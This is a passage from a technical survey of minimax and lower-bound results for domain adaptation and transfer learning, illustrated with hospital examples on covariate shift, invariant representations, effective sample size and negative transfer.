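Because the number of matches depends on the product of $n$ and $u$, unlabelled records can take the place of labelled ones. Urner analyses an algorithm that discards every source record with no match in the target sample and then fits a rule to the rest. If some rule in the class is perfect at the target, the number of labelled records required depends on the VC dimension and on how well the source covers the target, but not on $|X|$. The number of unlabelled records that guarantees success is

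$$u=\frac{2|X|\ln(3|X|/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, this is about 210,000 for ten yes/no features and 500 billion for thirty. The saving in labels is therefore real, but it is usable only when there are few features.

Unlabelled records are sometimes necessary even in a small problem. Suppose low and high potassium are both dangerous, and the source hospital's patients are split equally among low, normal and high levels. The target hospital wants a rule simple enough to remember, which flags everyone on one side of a single cut-off. Half of its patients have normal levels, and the other half have either all low or all high levels. Every such rule misclassifies at least one of the three groups, so its error is at least 50 per cent at one of the two possible targets. A few unlabelled target records can show which cut-off to use, which no amount of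 source data can do. In such cases, Urner proposes training any accurate model on the source data, using it to fill in the missing outcomes at the target, and fitting the simple rule to the result.

### Representations that look alike at both hospitals

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that reweighting also makes estimates highly variable and does not apply when the source fails to cover the target. Many researchers have turned to invariant representations. One neural network converts each patient's record into a set of features, and a second is trained to identify the patient's hospital from those features. Training continues until the second network fails. A classifier learns to predict the outcome from the same features, using the source's labels. This approach follows from the upper bound, since it makes both the source error and the distance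 between the patient mixes small.

Transforming the records so that the two hospitals' distributions match can also raise $\lambda$. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed this with an example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). In a hospital version of their example, patients have a disease when a lab value is between 1.5 and 3.5. Values are spread evenly from 1 to 2 at the source and from 3 to 4 at the target, so the rule "between 1.5 and 3.5" is perfect at both. Rescaling each hospital's values to run from 0 to 1 makes the two distributions identical, but disease now means a value above 0.5 at the source and below 0.5 at the target. Any rule based on the rescaled value is right at one hospital exactly where it is wrong at the other. Its two errors therefore always sum to 1, so a lower source error means a higher target error.

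In that example, half of the patients have the disease at each hospital. When the frequencies differ, a perfectly invariant representation always causes errors, whichever features the network finds. Suppose 5 per cent of the source's patients and 30 per cent of the target's have the disease. The features have the same distribution at both hospitals, so a classifier flags the same share $r$ of patients at both. If a share $p$ of a hospital's patients is ill and the classifier flags a share $r$, it misclassifies at least $|r-p|$ of them. The two errors therefore satisfy

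$$R_P+R_Q\;\ge\;|r-0.05|+|r-0.30|\;\ge\;0.25.$$

In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this inequality for any two frequencies. They were studying fairness between groups of people, but the argument also applies to hospitals. With frequencies of 5 and 30 per cent, at least one of the two errors is 12.5 per cent or more. If the classifier makes no errors at the source, it flags 5 per cent of patients at each hospital and misses at least 25 of the 30 sick patients in every hundred at the target. A rule that flagged nobody would do only slightly worse, missing all 30.

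Zhao and colleagues had derived a different bound, which also covers representations that are only partly invariant. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. Let $J_Y$ be the square root of this divergence between the hospitals' outcome frequencies and $J_Z$ the same quantity for the features. When $J_Y\ge J_Z$,

$$R_P+R_Q\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,(J_Y-J_Z)^2.$$

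In the paper, the divergence has a maximum of 1, which is correct for logarithms to base 2. For frequencies of 5 and 30 per cent, the divergence is then 0.085, and a perfectly invariant representation has a total error of at least 0.043. With natural logarithms, this bound would be only 0.030. The elementary bound of 0.25 is nearly six times as high as 0.043. It also extends to representations that are not perfectly invariant, because by Zhao and Gordon's argument it falls only by the difference between the shares of patients flagged at the two hospitals. If these shares differ by 5 percentage points, the total error is still at least 0.20.

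Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight. In the example with rescaled lab values, both their bound and the elementary bound are zero, but the errors sum to 1. An invariant representation can therefore fail even when disease frequencies are equal.

They also trained an invariant network to recognise digits, using three image collections in which the digits occur with different frequencies. Accuracy on the target collection rose quickly in the first ten or so rounds of training and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving. We would expect this pattern if stronger alignment does harm, but ordinary overfitting to the source could also contribute to it.

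These bounds apply only to methods that require an invariant representation, and they do not show that prediction at the new hospital is hard. If the disease looks the same at both hospitals but is more common at the new one, a representation that hides this difference discards useful information. A classifier without the invariance requirement could be right about every patient at both hospitals.

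### Stronger assumptions, abstention and local labels

The impossibility theorems can be avoided by an assumption that excludes one of the two worlds, for example that the same causal mechanisms operate at every hospital. Another response is to assign one world a lower probability. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case analysis overemphasises hard but rare problems. They instead use a Bayesian analysis, with a prior on the patient mixes and the true rule. Their lower bound depends on how uncertain the outcomes at the target hospital remain after the algorithm has seen all the data.

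In the interleaved example, suppose the prior gives a 95 per cent chance that even-numbered readings have the same outcome as their odd-numbered neighbours. The best prediction is then that the target's patients are healthy, with an average error of 5 per cent. If the prior makes both possibilities equally likely, the average error is 50 per cent again. We cannot tell from the data which prior is right, so the improvement comes entirely from medical knowledge.

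An algorithm may also be allowed to decline to predict, and *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes two forms of this. In PQ learning, the algorithm can abstain on individual patients who seem unlike those at the source hospital. In testable learning with distribution shift, it either supplies a classifier or rejects the whole target hospital. Stavropoulos gives the standard definition of testable learning, which requires the algorithm to accept when the two patient mixes are identical. If it accepts, its target error must be at most the sum of $\lambda$, the lowest source error in the class and a small margin. A hospital with the same patient mix but a different treatment policy therefore passes the test, but $\lambda$ may be so large there that the guarantee is worthless.

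Labelled target records remove the obstacle more directly. In the interleaved example, a single outcome from the target shows which world is real, but only because there are just two candidates. Dwork and colleagues consider an adversary who chooses the hospitals from a much richer set. They prove that labelled target records do not reduce the number of source records required until the target has about $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ of them, enough to train its own model. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, listed the value of a few labelled target records as an open question. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) studies this question for linear regression. The proof of its lower bound uses hospitals whose unlabelled records contain no information about the coefficients, so the analyst can learn how the target differs from the source only from recorded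 outcomes.

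## What does a different patient mix cost when the disease behaves the same?

The impossibility theorems do not apply when covariate shift holds exactly and the source hospitals treat, at least occasionally, every kind of patient found at the target. In that case, the difference in patient mix only raises the number of source records required. How many more are needed depends on what the analyst can assume about the link between measurements and outcome.

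### What a source record is worth

Suppose 10 per cent of patients at the source hospitals are over 65, compared with 50 per cent at the target. An analyst has 10,000 source records and wants to estimate the average length of stay at the target. If younger patients stay four days on average and older patients eight, the source average is about 4.4 days and the target's is 6, and more source records would not close this gap.

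The analyst can remove it by averaging within each age group and giving both averages a weight of one half. Only chance error then remains. If length of stay has variance $\sigma^2$ within each group, the variance of the estimate is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{0.5^2}{9{,}000}+\frac{0.5^2}{1{,}000}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{3{,}600}.$$

The 10,000 source records are therefore worth about 3,600 records from the target. Nine-tenths of the variance comes from the older patients, because only 1,000 records represent half of the target's population. Even with unlimited records from younger patients, the source data would be worth only 4,000 target records.

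In general, let $p_g$ be the share of group $g$ among $N$ source records and $q_g$ its share at the target. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{\sum_g q_g^2/p_g}.$$

The sum is 1 when the two mixes are equal and larger otherwise. Subtracting 1 gives the chi-square divergence, which is 1.78 in the example. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio $q_g/p_g$ over the target's patients, while the chi-square divergence averages the ratio itself, so groups that are rare in the source affect it much more. If only 1 per cent of source patients were over 65, the sum would be 25.3 and the 10,000 records would be worth about 400. The direction of transfer also matters, because if half of the source's patients and a tenth of the target's were over 65, the 10,000 records would be worth about 6,100.

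### Buying records on a budget

A research network can often choose where its records come from. Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, study how to divide a fixed budget among sources that charge different prices per record. The planner knows how common each group is at every source and at the target, but cannot recruit by group because a patient's group is known only after paying for the measurement. Under their sampling plan, the planner buys the combination of records with the largest effective sample size that the budget allows. This problem is convex, so a computer can solve it easily. The planner then weights each group's average by that group's share at the target, as in the length-of-stay example.

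Harding and colleagues prove that every plan and estimator has a worst-case squared error of at least $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the largest effective sample size the budget can buy. Their own plan matches this bound, including its constant, apart from terms that become negligible as the budget grows. To prove the lower bound, they draw the group averages at random from a bounded range and calculate how uncertain the averages remain after the data are collected. The range has to be bounded because any plan may, by chance, recruit nobody from some group, and if that group's average could be any number, the worst-case error would be infinite.

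In an example from the paper, a planner has \$1,000 to estimate the average body mass index of adults in a state where 25 per cent are physically active. An urban clinic charges \$1 per record, and 80 per cent of its patients are active. A rural clinic charges \$2 per record, and its patient mix matches the state's. The effective sample sizes below are calculated from the formula.

| Plan | Active patients | Inactive patients | Effective sample size |
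|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 urban records | 800 | 200 | 346 |
| 500 rural records, copying the state's mix | 125 | 375 | 500 |
| 152 urban and 424 rural records | 228 | 348 | 529 |

Copying the state's mix means buying only the expensive records. Compared with copying, the best plan has 27 fewer inactive patients and 103 more active ones. It beats copying by only 6 per cent here, but the difference can be much larger. Harding and colleagues simulated a yes/no prediction task with 20 numeric features and a budget of \$500. Their plan had an excess risk of about 2 percentage points, compared with more than 20 when they matched the target mix as closely as possible or bought equally from every source. Prices in one of their simulated settings ranged from 2 cents to \$4 per record, so hospitals whose records cost about the same would probably gain much less.

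For prediction, the analyst trains on all the records but weights each by $q_g/p_g$. In the age example, an older patient counts five times and a younger one 0.56 times. With $G$ groups, the smallest of which has share $q_{\min}$ at the target, the lower and upper bounds on excess risk are of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,q_{\min}}{n_{\text{eff}}}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{d\,G}{n_{\text{eff}}}},$$

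ignoring logarithms. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the rules within a single group. The bounds differ by a factor of 2 for two equally common groups and by a factor of 10 for ten. Harding and colleagues believe that this gap comes from their proof and not from the problem. By either bound, training on the 10,000 source records in the age example gives an excess risk about 1.7 times as high as training on 10,000 target records.

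The analyst also needs reasonably accurate group shares. If the shares are off by 1 per cent of their values, the worst-case error in estimating an average rises by at most about 6 per cent.

### When the form of the model is known

The effective sample size treats the groups as unrelated, so younger patients carry no information about older ones. If length of stay rises in a straight line with age, however, records of younger patients also help to predict how long older patients stay. The value of a source record then depends on the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely a record determines the model's parameters. Let $I_P$ and $I_Q$ be the information in one source record and one target record. For a large class of models, Ge and colleagues prove that no algorithm trained on $n$ source records can have a worst-case excess risk of lower order than

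$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(I_Q\,I_P^{-1}\right)}{n},$$

where the trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix $I_P^{-1}/n$ describes how uncertain the parameters remain after training, and $I_Q$ describes how much each parameter error matters for the target's patients.

This bound applies to the particular pair of hospitals, not just to the worst pair in some large set. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the source records most probable. Its error matches the bound up to a logarithmic factor if the model is correctly specified, meaning that some choice of parameters gives the true relationship. The constant in the lower bound is small, at 1/50, as is usual for such proofs.

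Suppose a linear model without an intercept uses ten independent lab values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at the source. If the target has the same distribution, the trace is 10. If every mean is one standard deviation higher at the target, Ge and colleagues' formula gives 20, so 10,000 source records are as useful as 5,000 local ones. For the same shift, the chi-square sum is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the effective sample size is less than one record. The two results differ so much because the formula uses the knowledge that the relationship is linear, while the chi-square sum does not.

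A source record can be worth more than a local one when lab values vary more at the source, because widely spread values determine a slope better. If the means agree but the target's standard deviations are half the source's, the trace is 2.5, and each source record is worth four local records.

These results hold only for large samples. In the linear case, the guarantee for maximum likelihood requires a number of records that grows from about $d$ to about $d^3$, ignoring constants, as the shift in the means increases.

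In a linear model, poor coverage means that a feature hardly varies at the source. A hospital that gives nearly every patient the same dose of a drug has little information about what a different dose would do. Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, found that, for uncorrelated features centred on zero, the limit is proportional to

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\text{variance of feature } i \text{ at the target}}{\text{variance of feature } i \text{ at the source}},$$

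provided the coefficients may be large. If nine of ten features vary equally at both hospitals and the dose varies a hundred times as much at the target, the sum is 109 instead of 10. An earlier lower bound multiplied the smallest ratio by $d$, which gives 10 in this case and misses the problem with the dose entirely. For such features, Lei and colleagues also proved that the best linear estimator comes within 25 per cent of the minimax risk, as it does for a single lab value.

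### When the form is wrong

Suppose the probability of a complication is the square of a severity score between 0 and 1, but the analyst fits a straight line by least squares. The source's patients are spread evenly over the scale. With unlimited records, the fitted line predicts a risk equal to the score minus one sixth. The target's patients are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. Their average risk is 81 per cent, but the line predicts an average of 73 per cent, and more source records would not correct this gap.

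Weighting can correct it. If the analyst gives a weight of 5 to source patients with scores above 0.8 and a weight of zero to everyone else, the fit approaches the best straight line for the target, but it uses only 2,000 of the 10,000 source records. Ge and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer when the model is misspecified, while a weighted version converges to the best available one. Their error guarantee for the weighted version requires a limit on how much more common any kind of patient is at the target than at the source.

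When the model is correct, weighting wastes records, and the error bound for weighted likelihood is never lower than the bound for unweighted likelihood. When the model is wrong, Ge and colleagues prove that weighting is optimal, but only for a specially constructed set of problems, and they have no general lower bound. An analyst who is unsure whether the model is correct therefore has no theorem for deciding whether to weight. In the example with ten lab values, weighting as a precaution would leave almost no usable data.

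### When the form is unknown

Nonparametric regression assumes only that patients with similar measurements have similar average outcomes. To predict for a new patient, an algorithm might average the outcomes of the most similar patients on record. Its accuracy then depends on how many training patients resemble each target patient, and two earlier papers introduced ways to measure this coverage.

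Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, studied yes/no outcomes. They drew a small ball around a target patient and took the ratio of the share of the target's patients inside it to the share of the source's. Their transfer exponent describes how fast this ratio can grow as the ball shrinks. (Later work uses the same name for $\rho$, which compares excess risks.) The exponent is zero when no kind of patient is more than a fixed number of times as common at the target as at the source. It is 1 if the source's patients fill a plane of two lab values while the target's all lie on a line in that plane. It is infinite for transfer from the line to the plane. Their lower bounds apply even to an algorithm that knows both patient mixes exactly, so collecting more unlabelled records cannot improve the rate.

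Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022) developed a finer measure for numerical outcomes in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*. In *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022), they credit Kpotufe and Martinet as their inspiration.

Both measures become infinite when a lab value has no upper limit. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, replaces them with the transfer function

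$$\mathcal{T}(\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\!\left[p(x)^{-\gamma}\right],$$

where $p$ is the density of the source's patients. The function is large when many target patients have measurements that are rare at the source. Let $\gamma^*$ be the point beyond which it is infinite. Let $r=2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)$ be the usual exponent for a curve with $d$ features and smoothness $\alpha$, where $\alpha=1$ means that the slope is limited. With source records only, Zamolodtchikov's upper bound on the squared error is of order

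$$n^{-\min(\gamma^*,\,r)},$$

possibly with an exponent slightly below $\gamma^*$ and ignoring logarithms. The lower bound has the same exponent, so no algorithm can do better on every pair of hospitals with the given indices. The algorithm that achieves the rate chooses a different number of neighbours for each patient and uses more of them where records are dense. It must know $\alpha$, but it doesn't need to know $\gamma^*$ or either patient mix.

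Suppose a lab value has an exponential distribution, with mean 1 at the source and mean 2 at the target. Then $p(x)=e^{-x}$ and $\mathcal{T}(\gamma)=0.5/(0.5-\gamma)$, so $\gamma^*$ is 0.5. With one feature and a limited slope, $r$ is 2/3. The squared error therefore falls as $n^{-1/2}$ with source records, but would fall as $n^{-2/3}$ with target records. The highest values cause the slower rate. Among 10,000 source patients, we expect only one to have a value above 9.2, but 1 per cent of target patients do. Predictions for that 1 per cent, a share equal to $10{,}000^{-1/2}$, are little better than guesses.

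The chi-square divergence is infinite for this pair, so the formula gives the source records an effective sample size of zero. That is too low for learning a curve with bounded outcomes, because a large error on a small share of patients adds little to the average error. If the target's mean were at most 1.5 times the source's, the error would fall at the same rate as with local records.

### Adding local records

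In many earlier analyses, the best rate with both kinds of record was the better of the two rates achieved separately. Zamolodtchikov finds conditions under which the combination does better. For the exponential example, with 10,000 source records and constants and logarithms ignored, the squared errors are:

| Local records | Source records only | Local records only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
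| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0046 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |

The first 100 local records do not change the order of the error. Between 100 and 10,000 local records, the error is of order $(nm)^{-1/3}$, and both samples help reduce it. The source hospital supplies most of the records for patients with low values, and the target hospital supplies most of those for patients with high values. Once there are as many local records as source records, the source data no longer improve the rate.

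In *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation*, Zhou and Yang (2025) had already proved that this can happen when a lab value lies between 0 and 1. In their setting, the target's values are spread evenly and the source's have density $ax^{a-1}$, so low values are rare at the source. With $a=4$, a tenth of the target's patients have values below 0.1, but only one in 10,000 source patients does. For a curve with limited slope, their formulas give exactly the numbers in the table.

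Zhou and Yang compare their rate with two earlier ones. For the same two patient mixes, and again ignoring constants, 10,000 source records are worth about 100 local ones under the rate derived from Kpotufe and Martinet's exponent, which concerns classification. They are worth about 250 under Pathak, Ma and Wainwright's measure and about 1,000 under Zhou and Yang's analysis. These results are consistent because the two older rates allow for the worst pair of hospitals with a given value of the measure, while Zhou and Yang fix the pair in advance and let only the curve vary. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright's proof uses a pair in which the lab value takes only discrete levels.

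The transfer function does not give the correct rate of $n^{-1/2}$ in this case either. Its index is 1/3, which would suggest an error of $n^{-1/3}$ from source records. Zamolodtchikov acknowledges the mismatch. The theory assumes that the share of patients in any small ball is roughly proportional to the density at its centre. This assumption fails where a density drops to zero at a point, as in Zhou and Yang's setting, and for normal distributions. Many lab values are close to normal, so the restriction is serious in practice.

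### Smooth relationships and poor coverage

In *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, Viel (2026) proves that assuming a very smooth relationship between measurements and outcome does not always make up for missing patients. The paper concerns estimating the average of some quantity over the target's patients, such as the average outcome or the error rate of an existing model, from labelled source records and unlabelled target records.

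Viel measures coverage by a number $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. With source density $p$ and target density $q$, the main condition is that the integral of $q^2/p^{\kappa}$ stays below a fixed limit. At $\kappa=1$, this amounts to a limit on the chi-square divergence. The lower bound on the worst-case squared error is of order

$$\frac{1}{n^{\kappa}(\ln n)^2},$$

and it holds however many bounded derivatives the relationship has. Matching each target patient to similar source patients achieves $n^{-\kappa}$ if the relationship is smooth enough for the number of features, so the bound is tight up to the logarithm.

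For exponentially distributed lab values, the squared error falls as $1/n$ as long as the target's mean is less than twice the source's. If the target's mean is four times the source's, $\kappa$ is about 0.5. In the worst case over hospitals with that $\kappa$, halving the squared error takes about four times as many source records instead of twice as many. Learning the whole curve can't be easier than estimating the average, because an accurate curve and enough unlabelled target records would give an accurate average.

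Smoothness helps in Zhou and Yang's setting. With $a=4$, the error from source records falls as $n^{-1/2}$ when the curve has limited slope and as $n^{-0.79}$ for a smoother curve with $\alpha=5$. The rate approaches $n^{-1}$ as the curve gets smoother. The rare patients in this setting have values just below those of patients the source hospital sees often, so an algorithm can extend a smooth curve to reach them. When a lab value has no upper limit, the rare patients may be far from any source patient, and Viel notes that distant records contain no relevant information about them, even if the curve is smooth.

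## How much do outside records help when the link between patient and outcome differs?

Under concept shift, the relationship between patient and outcome in the source records differs from the one to be learned for the target hospital. Suppose the target supplies $m$ labelled records in addition to the $Kn$ from the sources.

Lower bounds on error in this setting usually have two terms. The first covers what the hospitals have in common, and it shrinks with more records from any of them. The second covers the difference between the source and target hospitals, and it shrinks only with more records from the target hospital.

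### Many features, few of which matter

Consider a linear model with $d$ features, of which only $s$ affect the outcome at the target. Let $h$ be a limit on the sum of the absolute differences between a source's coefficients and the target's. A sum of 0.1 could come from one coefficient that differs by 0.1 or from a hundred that each differ by 0.001. Let $N=Kn+m$ be the total number of records, and let the noise in the outcome have standard deviation 1. For independent, standardised features, Lim and Kolar (2026), in *Joint-Sparse Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Multi-Output Regression*, prove that the worst-case excess risk of every algorithm is at least of order

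$$\frac{s\,\omega}{N}+\min\!\left(h^2,\;h\sqrt{\frac{\omega}{m}},\;\frac{s\,\omega}{m}\right),\qquad \omega=1+\ln\frac{e\,d}{s}.$$

The factor $\omega$ includes the extra error that comes from having to find out which features matter. Lim and Kolar credit this form of the rate to earlier papers by Li, Cai and Li and by Tian and Feng.

As with the single lab value whose average might differ, the first quantity in the minimum is the largest error from ignoring the difference, and the last is the error from using local data alone. The middle quantity is the error from learning the difference locally. With $m$ records, an algorithm cannot reliably detect a change smaller than about $\sqrt{\omega/m}$ in a single coefficient. A total difference of $h$ allows about $h/\sqrt{\omega/m}$ changes of that size. Each adds $\omega/m$ to the squared error, for a total of $h\sqrt{\omega/m}$.

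The example has 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, with 500 local records and 99,500 outside ones. With all constants set to 1, the local records alone give an error of 0.13. The last column of the table gives the number of local records needed to match each row's error without outside data.

| Coefficient difference $h$ | Limit with all 100,000 records | Equivalent number of local records |
|---|---|---|
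| 0 | 0.0007 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 6,200 |
| 0.3 | 0.035 | 1,900 |
| 1 | 0.116 | 570 |
| 1.15 or more | 0.13 | 500 |

At $h=1$, the 99,500 outside records are worth about 70 local ones. Ten times as many outside records would leave the limit at 0.115, whereas another 500 local records would lower it to 0.067.

Hospitals often want to predict several outcomes from the same measurements. Lim and Kolar's main theorem covers $q$ outcomes that depend on the same $s$ features, and it bounds the error averaged over outcomes by $r_{\text{pool}}+r_{\text{shift}}$, where

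$$r_{\text{pool}}=\frac{s\,\omega_q}{N},\qquad r_{\text{shift}}=\min\!\left(\frac{h^2}{q},\;\frac{h}{\sqrt q}\sqrt{\frac{\omega_q}{m}},\;\frac{s\,\omega_q}{m}\right),\qquad \omega_q=1+\frac1q\ln\frac{e\,d}{s}.$$

For each feature, $h$ now uses the Euclidean length of the difference across all outcomes. The relevant features have to be found only once for all outcomes, so with ten outcomes the factor falls from 6.6 to 1.6 and the error from local data alone falls from 0.13 to 0.03. Because the local estimates are better, outside records help less. If every outcome has the same coefficient differences, outside records stop helping once these differences sum to 0.56 per outcome, compared with 1.15 when there is only one outcome.

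One of Lim and Kolar's methods matches this limit when the difference is small, if the number of sources is at most a constant times the number of relevant features. Another matches it when the difference is intermediate. When the difference is large, both methods have weaker guarantees than local data alone. Lim and Kolar close this gap by moving the estimate to the nearest set of coefficients compatible with the local records, but this step requires knowing $s$, and they did not test it.

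### When outside records do harm

Negative transfer occurs when source data raise the error at the target. Extra records never raise the minimax risk, because an algorithm can ignore them. Negative transfer therefore results from particular methods, and pooling is the most prone to it.

In the example with 1,000 features, pooling almost reproduces the sources' coefficients. If $h=1$ and the whole difference lies in one coefficient, pooling has an error of about 1, nearly eight times the error from local data alone. If the same total is spread evenly over 100 coefficients, the squared differences add up to 0.01 and pooling does very well. The sum of the differences, $h$, therefore determines the worst case but not whether pooling will harm a particular hospital.

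With several sources, the direction in which each differs from the target matters too. Lim and Kolar simulated a target with 100 records and three sources with 500 each, using 200 features and ten outcomes. When the sources' differences cancelled out, pooling the records cut the squared error to about an eighth of that from local data alone. Pooling raised the error to about nine times the local-only level when all three sources differed from the target greatly and in the same way. A method that used the local records to correct a combined estimate did better on average than local data alone in both cases, but in the second case it did worse in 18 of 100 runs.

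The corrected method was also tested on 26,985 T-cells from bone marrow, where the task was to predict the proteins on a cell's surface from the activity of its genes. Here the domains were cell types, not hospitals. Adding data from other cell types gave better predictions than using the target cell type alone in 43 of 48 cases. Error was measured as a fraction of the error of a prediction that ignores gene activity. This fraction typically fell by 0.029 for cell types with fewer than 400 cells and by 0.007 for larger ones. This agrees with the theory, under which outside data should help most where local records are few.

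Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Quantile Regression with Distribution Shift*, give a condition for avoiding negative transfer. Quantile regression predicts a chosen percentile of the outcome, such as the length of stay that 90 per cent of similar patients will not exceed. Let $f$ be the density of the target's outcomes at that percentile, which is high when many patients have outcomes close to it. Their method has a better guarantee than local data alone if the sources are informative enough and

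$$h\;\ll\;\frac{s}{f}\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{m}}.$$

The right-hand side is the error of the local estimate, summed over all coefficients. With $f=1$ and the numbers used above, it is about 1.2, close to the value of $h$ in the table at which outside records stop helping. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a source that fails it may still help.

Outside records can also do harm when the coefficients are identical, if the outcomes at the source are much noisier. Let $f_P$ and $f_Q$ be the densities at the source and target. In large samples with few features, pooling with one source of $n$ records is worse than using local data alone when

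$$n f_P\;<\;\left(\sqrt{1+\frac nm}-1\right)m f_Q.$$

For hospitals of equal size, this happens when the source's density is below 41 per cent of the target's. If the noise is normal, this means its standard deviation is more than 2.4 times as large at the source as at the target. Giving the noisy records less weight would avoid the loss, so the loss again comes from pooling and not from a limit on the information in the records.

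However, noise reduces the value of a source record for any method. In Bai and colleagues' lower bound, the pooled term for the squared error is of order $s\ln d/(Knf_P)$ when the sources are alike, so a source whose density $f_P$ is a tenth as high needs ten times as many records. Their guarantee for the method has $f_P^2$ in place of $f_P$, so it would require a hundred times as many. They attribute the gap to measuring the information near the percentile differently in the two proofs.

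### When the difference is smoother than the curve

A linear model may be too simple for the relationship at either hospital. Lin and Reimherr (2025), in *Fixed-Gaussian Spectral Algorithms*, study unknown curves instead, with one source of $n$ records and the same patient mix at both hospitals. Let $\alpha_P$ be the smoothness of the source's curve and $\alpha_\Delta$ the smoothness of the difference between the two curves, roughly the number of derivatives of limited size. Let $R$ be the size of the difference, and fix the size of the source's curve at 1. Their lower bound on the squared error is of order

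$$n^{-2\alpha_P/(2\alpha_P+d)}+R^2\,m^{-2\alpha_\Delta/(2\alpha_\Delta+d)}$$

when there are many more source records than local ones.

The proof uses two easy special cases. If the curves are identical, the algorithm has $n+m$ records of one curve, and the standard limit for that many records applies. If the source's curve is zero everywhere and the algorithm knows this, the source records contain no information, and the algorithm must learn the difference from the $m$ local records. Both cases belong to the set of allowed problems, so the worst-case error is at least the larger of the two limits, which is at least half their sum.

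A smooth difference between source and target can be learned from relatively few target records, as the second exponent shows. For example, the risk of death may rise and fall irregularly with a lab value, while earlier treatment at the target hospital lowers that risk by an amount that changes only gradually with the value. An analyst can fit a curve to the source data, subtract its predictions from the target outcomes, and fit a much smoother curve to what remains. The prediction for the target is the sum of the two curves.

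With one lab value, $\alpha_P=1$, $\alpha_\Delta=3$, $R=1$ and the same numbers of records as before, the formula gives an error of 0.005, versus 0.016 from local records alone. The outside data reduce the error as much as about 2,100 additional local records would. If the difference were as irregular as the source's curve, the local term alone would be 0.016, and the outside data would not improve the rate.

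Lin and Reimherr prove that this procedure achieves the same rates in $n$ and $m$, up to logarithms, even when the smoothness of the curves is unknown. Earlier guarantees for it multiplied the error of the source curve by a factor that grew with $m$, which implied, implausibly, that more local records could make the result worse. The lower bound and the guarantee still differ in how they depend on the size of the difference. The second term is proportional to $R^2$ in the lower bound, but to $R^2$ plus the noise variance in the guarantee. When the difference is small compared with the noise, the true limit could be well below the guarantee.

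They also argue that the benefit of transfer depends on the ratio of the difference to the source's signal, not just the difference. This ratio determines when additional source records stop helping, because it compares the two terms. In their simulations with 200 local records, raising the number of source records $n$ from 200 to 1,500 kept reducing the error when the ratio was 0.25 but hardly changed it when the ratio was 4. The error from learning a given difference does not depend on the strength of the source's signal.

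### Early bounds for small neural networks

In 2020, Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues, in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning*, derived limits of this kind for linear models without sparsity and for neural networks with one hidden layer. They measured the difference between the tasks by a transfer distance $\Delta$. In the linear model, $\Delta^2$ is the excess risk that the source's true coefficients would have at the target. Let $D$ be the effective number of parameters and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. When $\Delta^2$ is at least about $0.7\,\sigma^2D/m$, their lower bound for the linear model is

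$$\frac{\sigma^2D}{256\,m},$$

however many source records there are. When $\Delta$ is very small, the bound is instead a multiple of $\Delta^2$ plus a term that falls with the total number of records, after an adjustment for differences in patient mix. Between these cases, it is roughly proportional to $\Delta^2$.

The constants in these bounds are too small to be useful for planning a study. With 100 features, 500 local records and a noise variance of 1, the bound for distant tasks is 0.0008, while ordinary least squares on the local records has an excess risk of about 0.25. The network results cover only two-layer networks in which one layer's weights are fixed and known, and Mousavi Kalan and colleagues warn against applying them to deep networks. In their simulations with a distant source, the error leveled off as source records increased but kept falling as target records increased.

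Lei and colleagues later obtained a much tighter result for linear regression. They estimate the coefficients separately at the source and target hospitals, then choose the combination with the best worst-case guarantee, given limits on the size of the coefficients and on how much they differ between the hospitals. The combined estimate's risk is at most 27 times the minimax risk when the features' covariance matrices at the two hospitals have the same principal directions.

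### When only a few mechanisms have changed

A small change in how records are made can alter every coefficient of a prediction model. For example, a new scanner may affect a thousand image features through a few settings. The sum of the coefficient differences could then be large, and judging by the bound for sparse regression, outside data would seem to be of little use.

*When few labeled target data suffice* instead measures the change by its dimension $r$, the number of independent ways in which the mechanisms that produce the data have changed. It assumes a linear model in which the disease causes the measurements, as in much of diagnosis. With $d$ features and $m$ local labels, the excess risk from local data alone, labelled and unlabelled, is at least of order $\min(d/m,\,1)$ times the variance of the outcome. With enough source records and, for some kinds of change, enough unlabelled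 target records, the part of the limit that depends on local labels is of order $r/m$. Ignoring constants, a model with 1,000 features needs about 20,000 local labels to reach an excess risk of 5 per cent of the outcome's variance from local data alone. If the new scanner introduces three independent disturbances, about 60 local labels are enough when those additional records are available.

For the scanner, the disturbances add variance to the features in only $r$ directions, which an analyst can find by comparing unlabelled images from the two hospitals. The analyst then uses the source data to train a model that does not use those directions. Finally, the analyst uses the local labels to determine how far to adjust the model along $r$ directions calculated from the unlabelled images.

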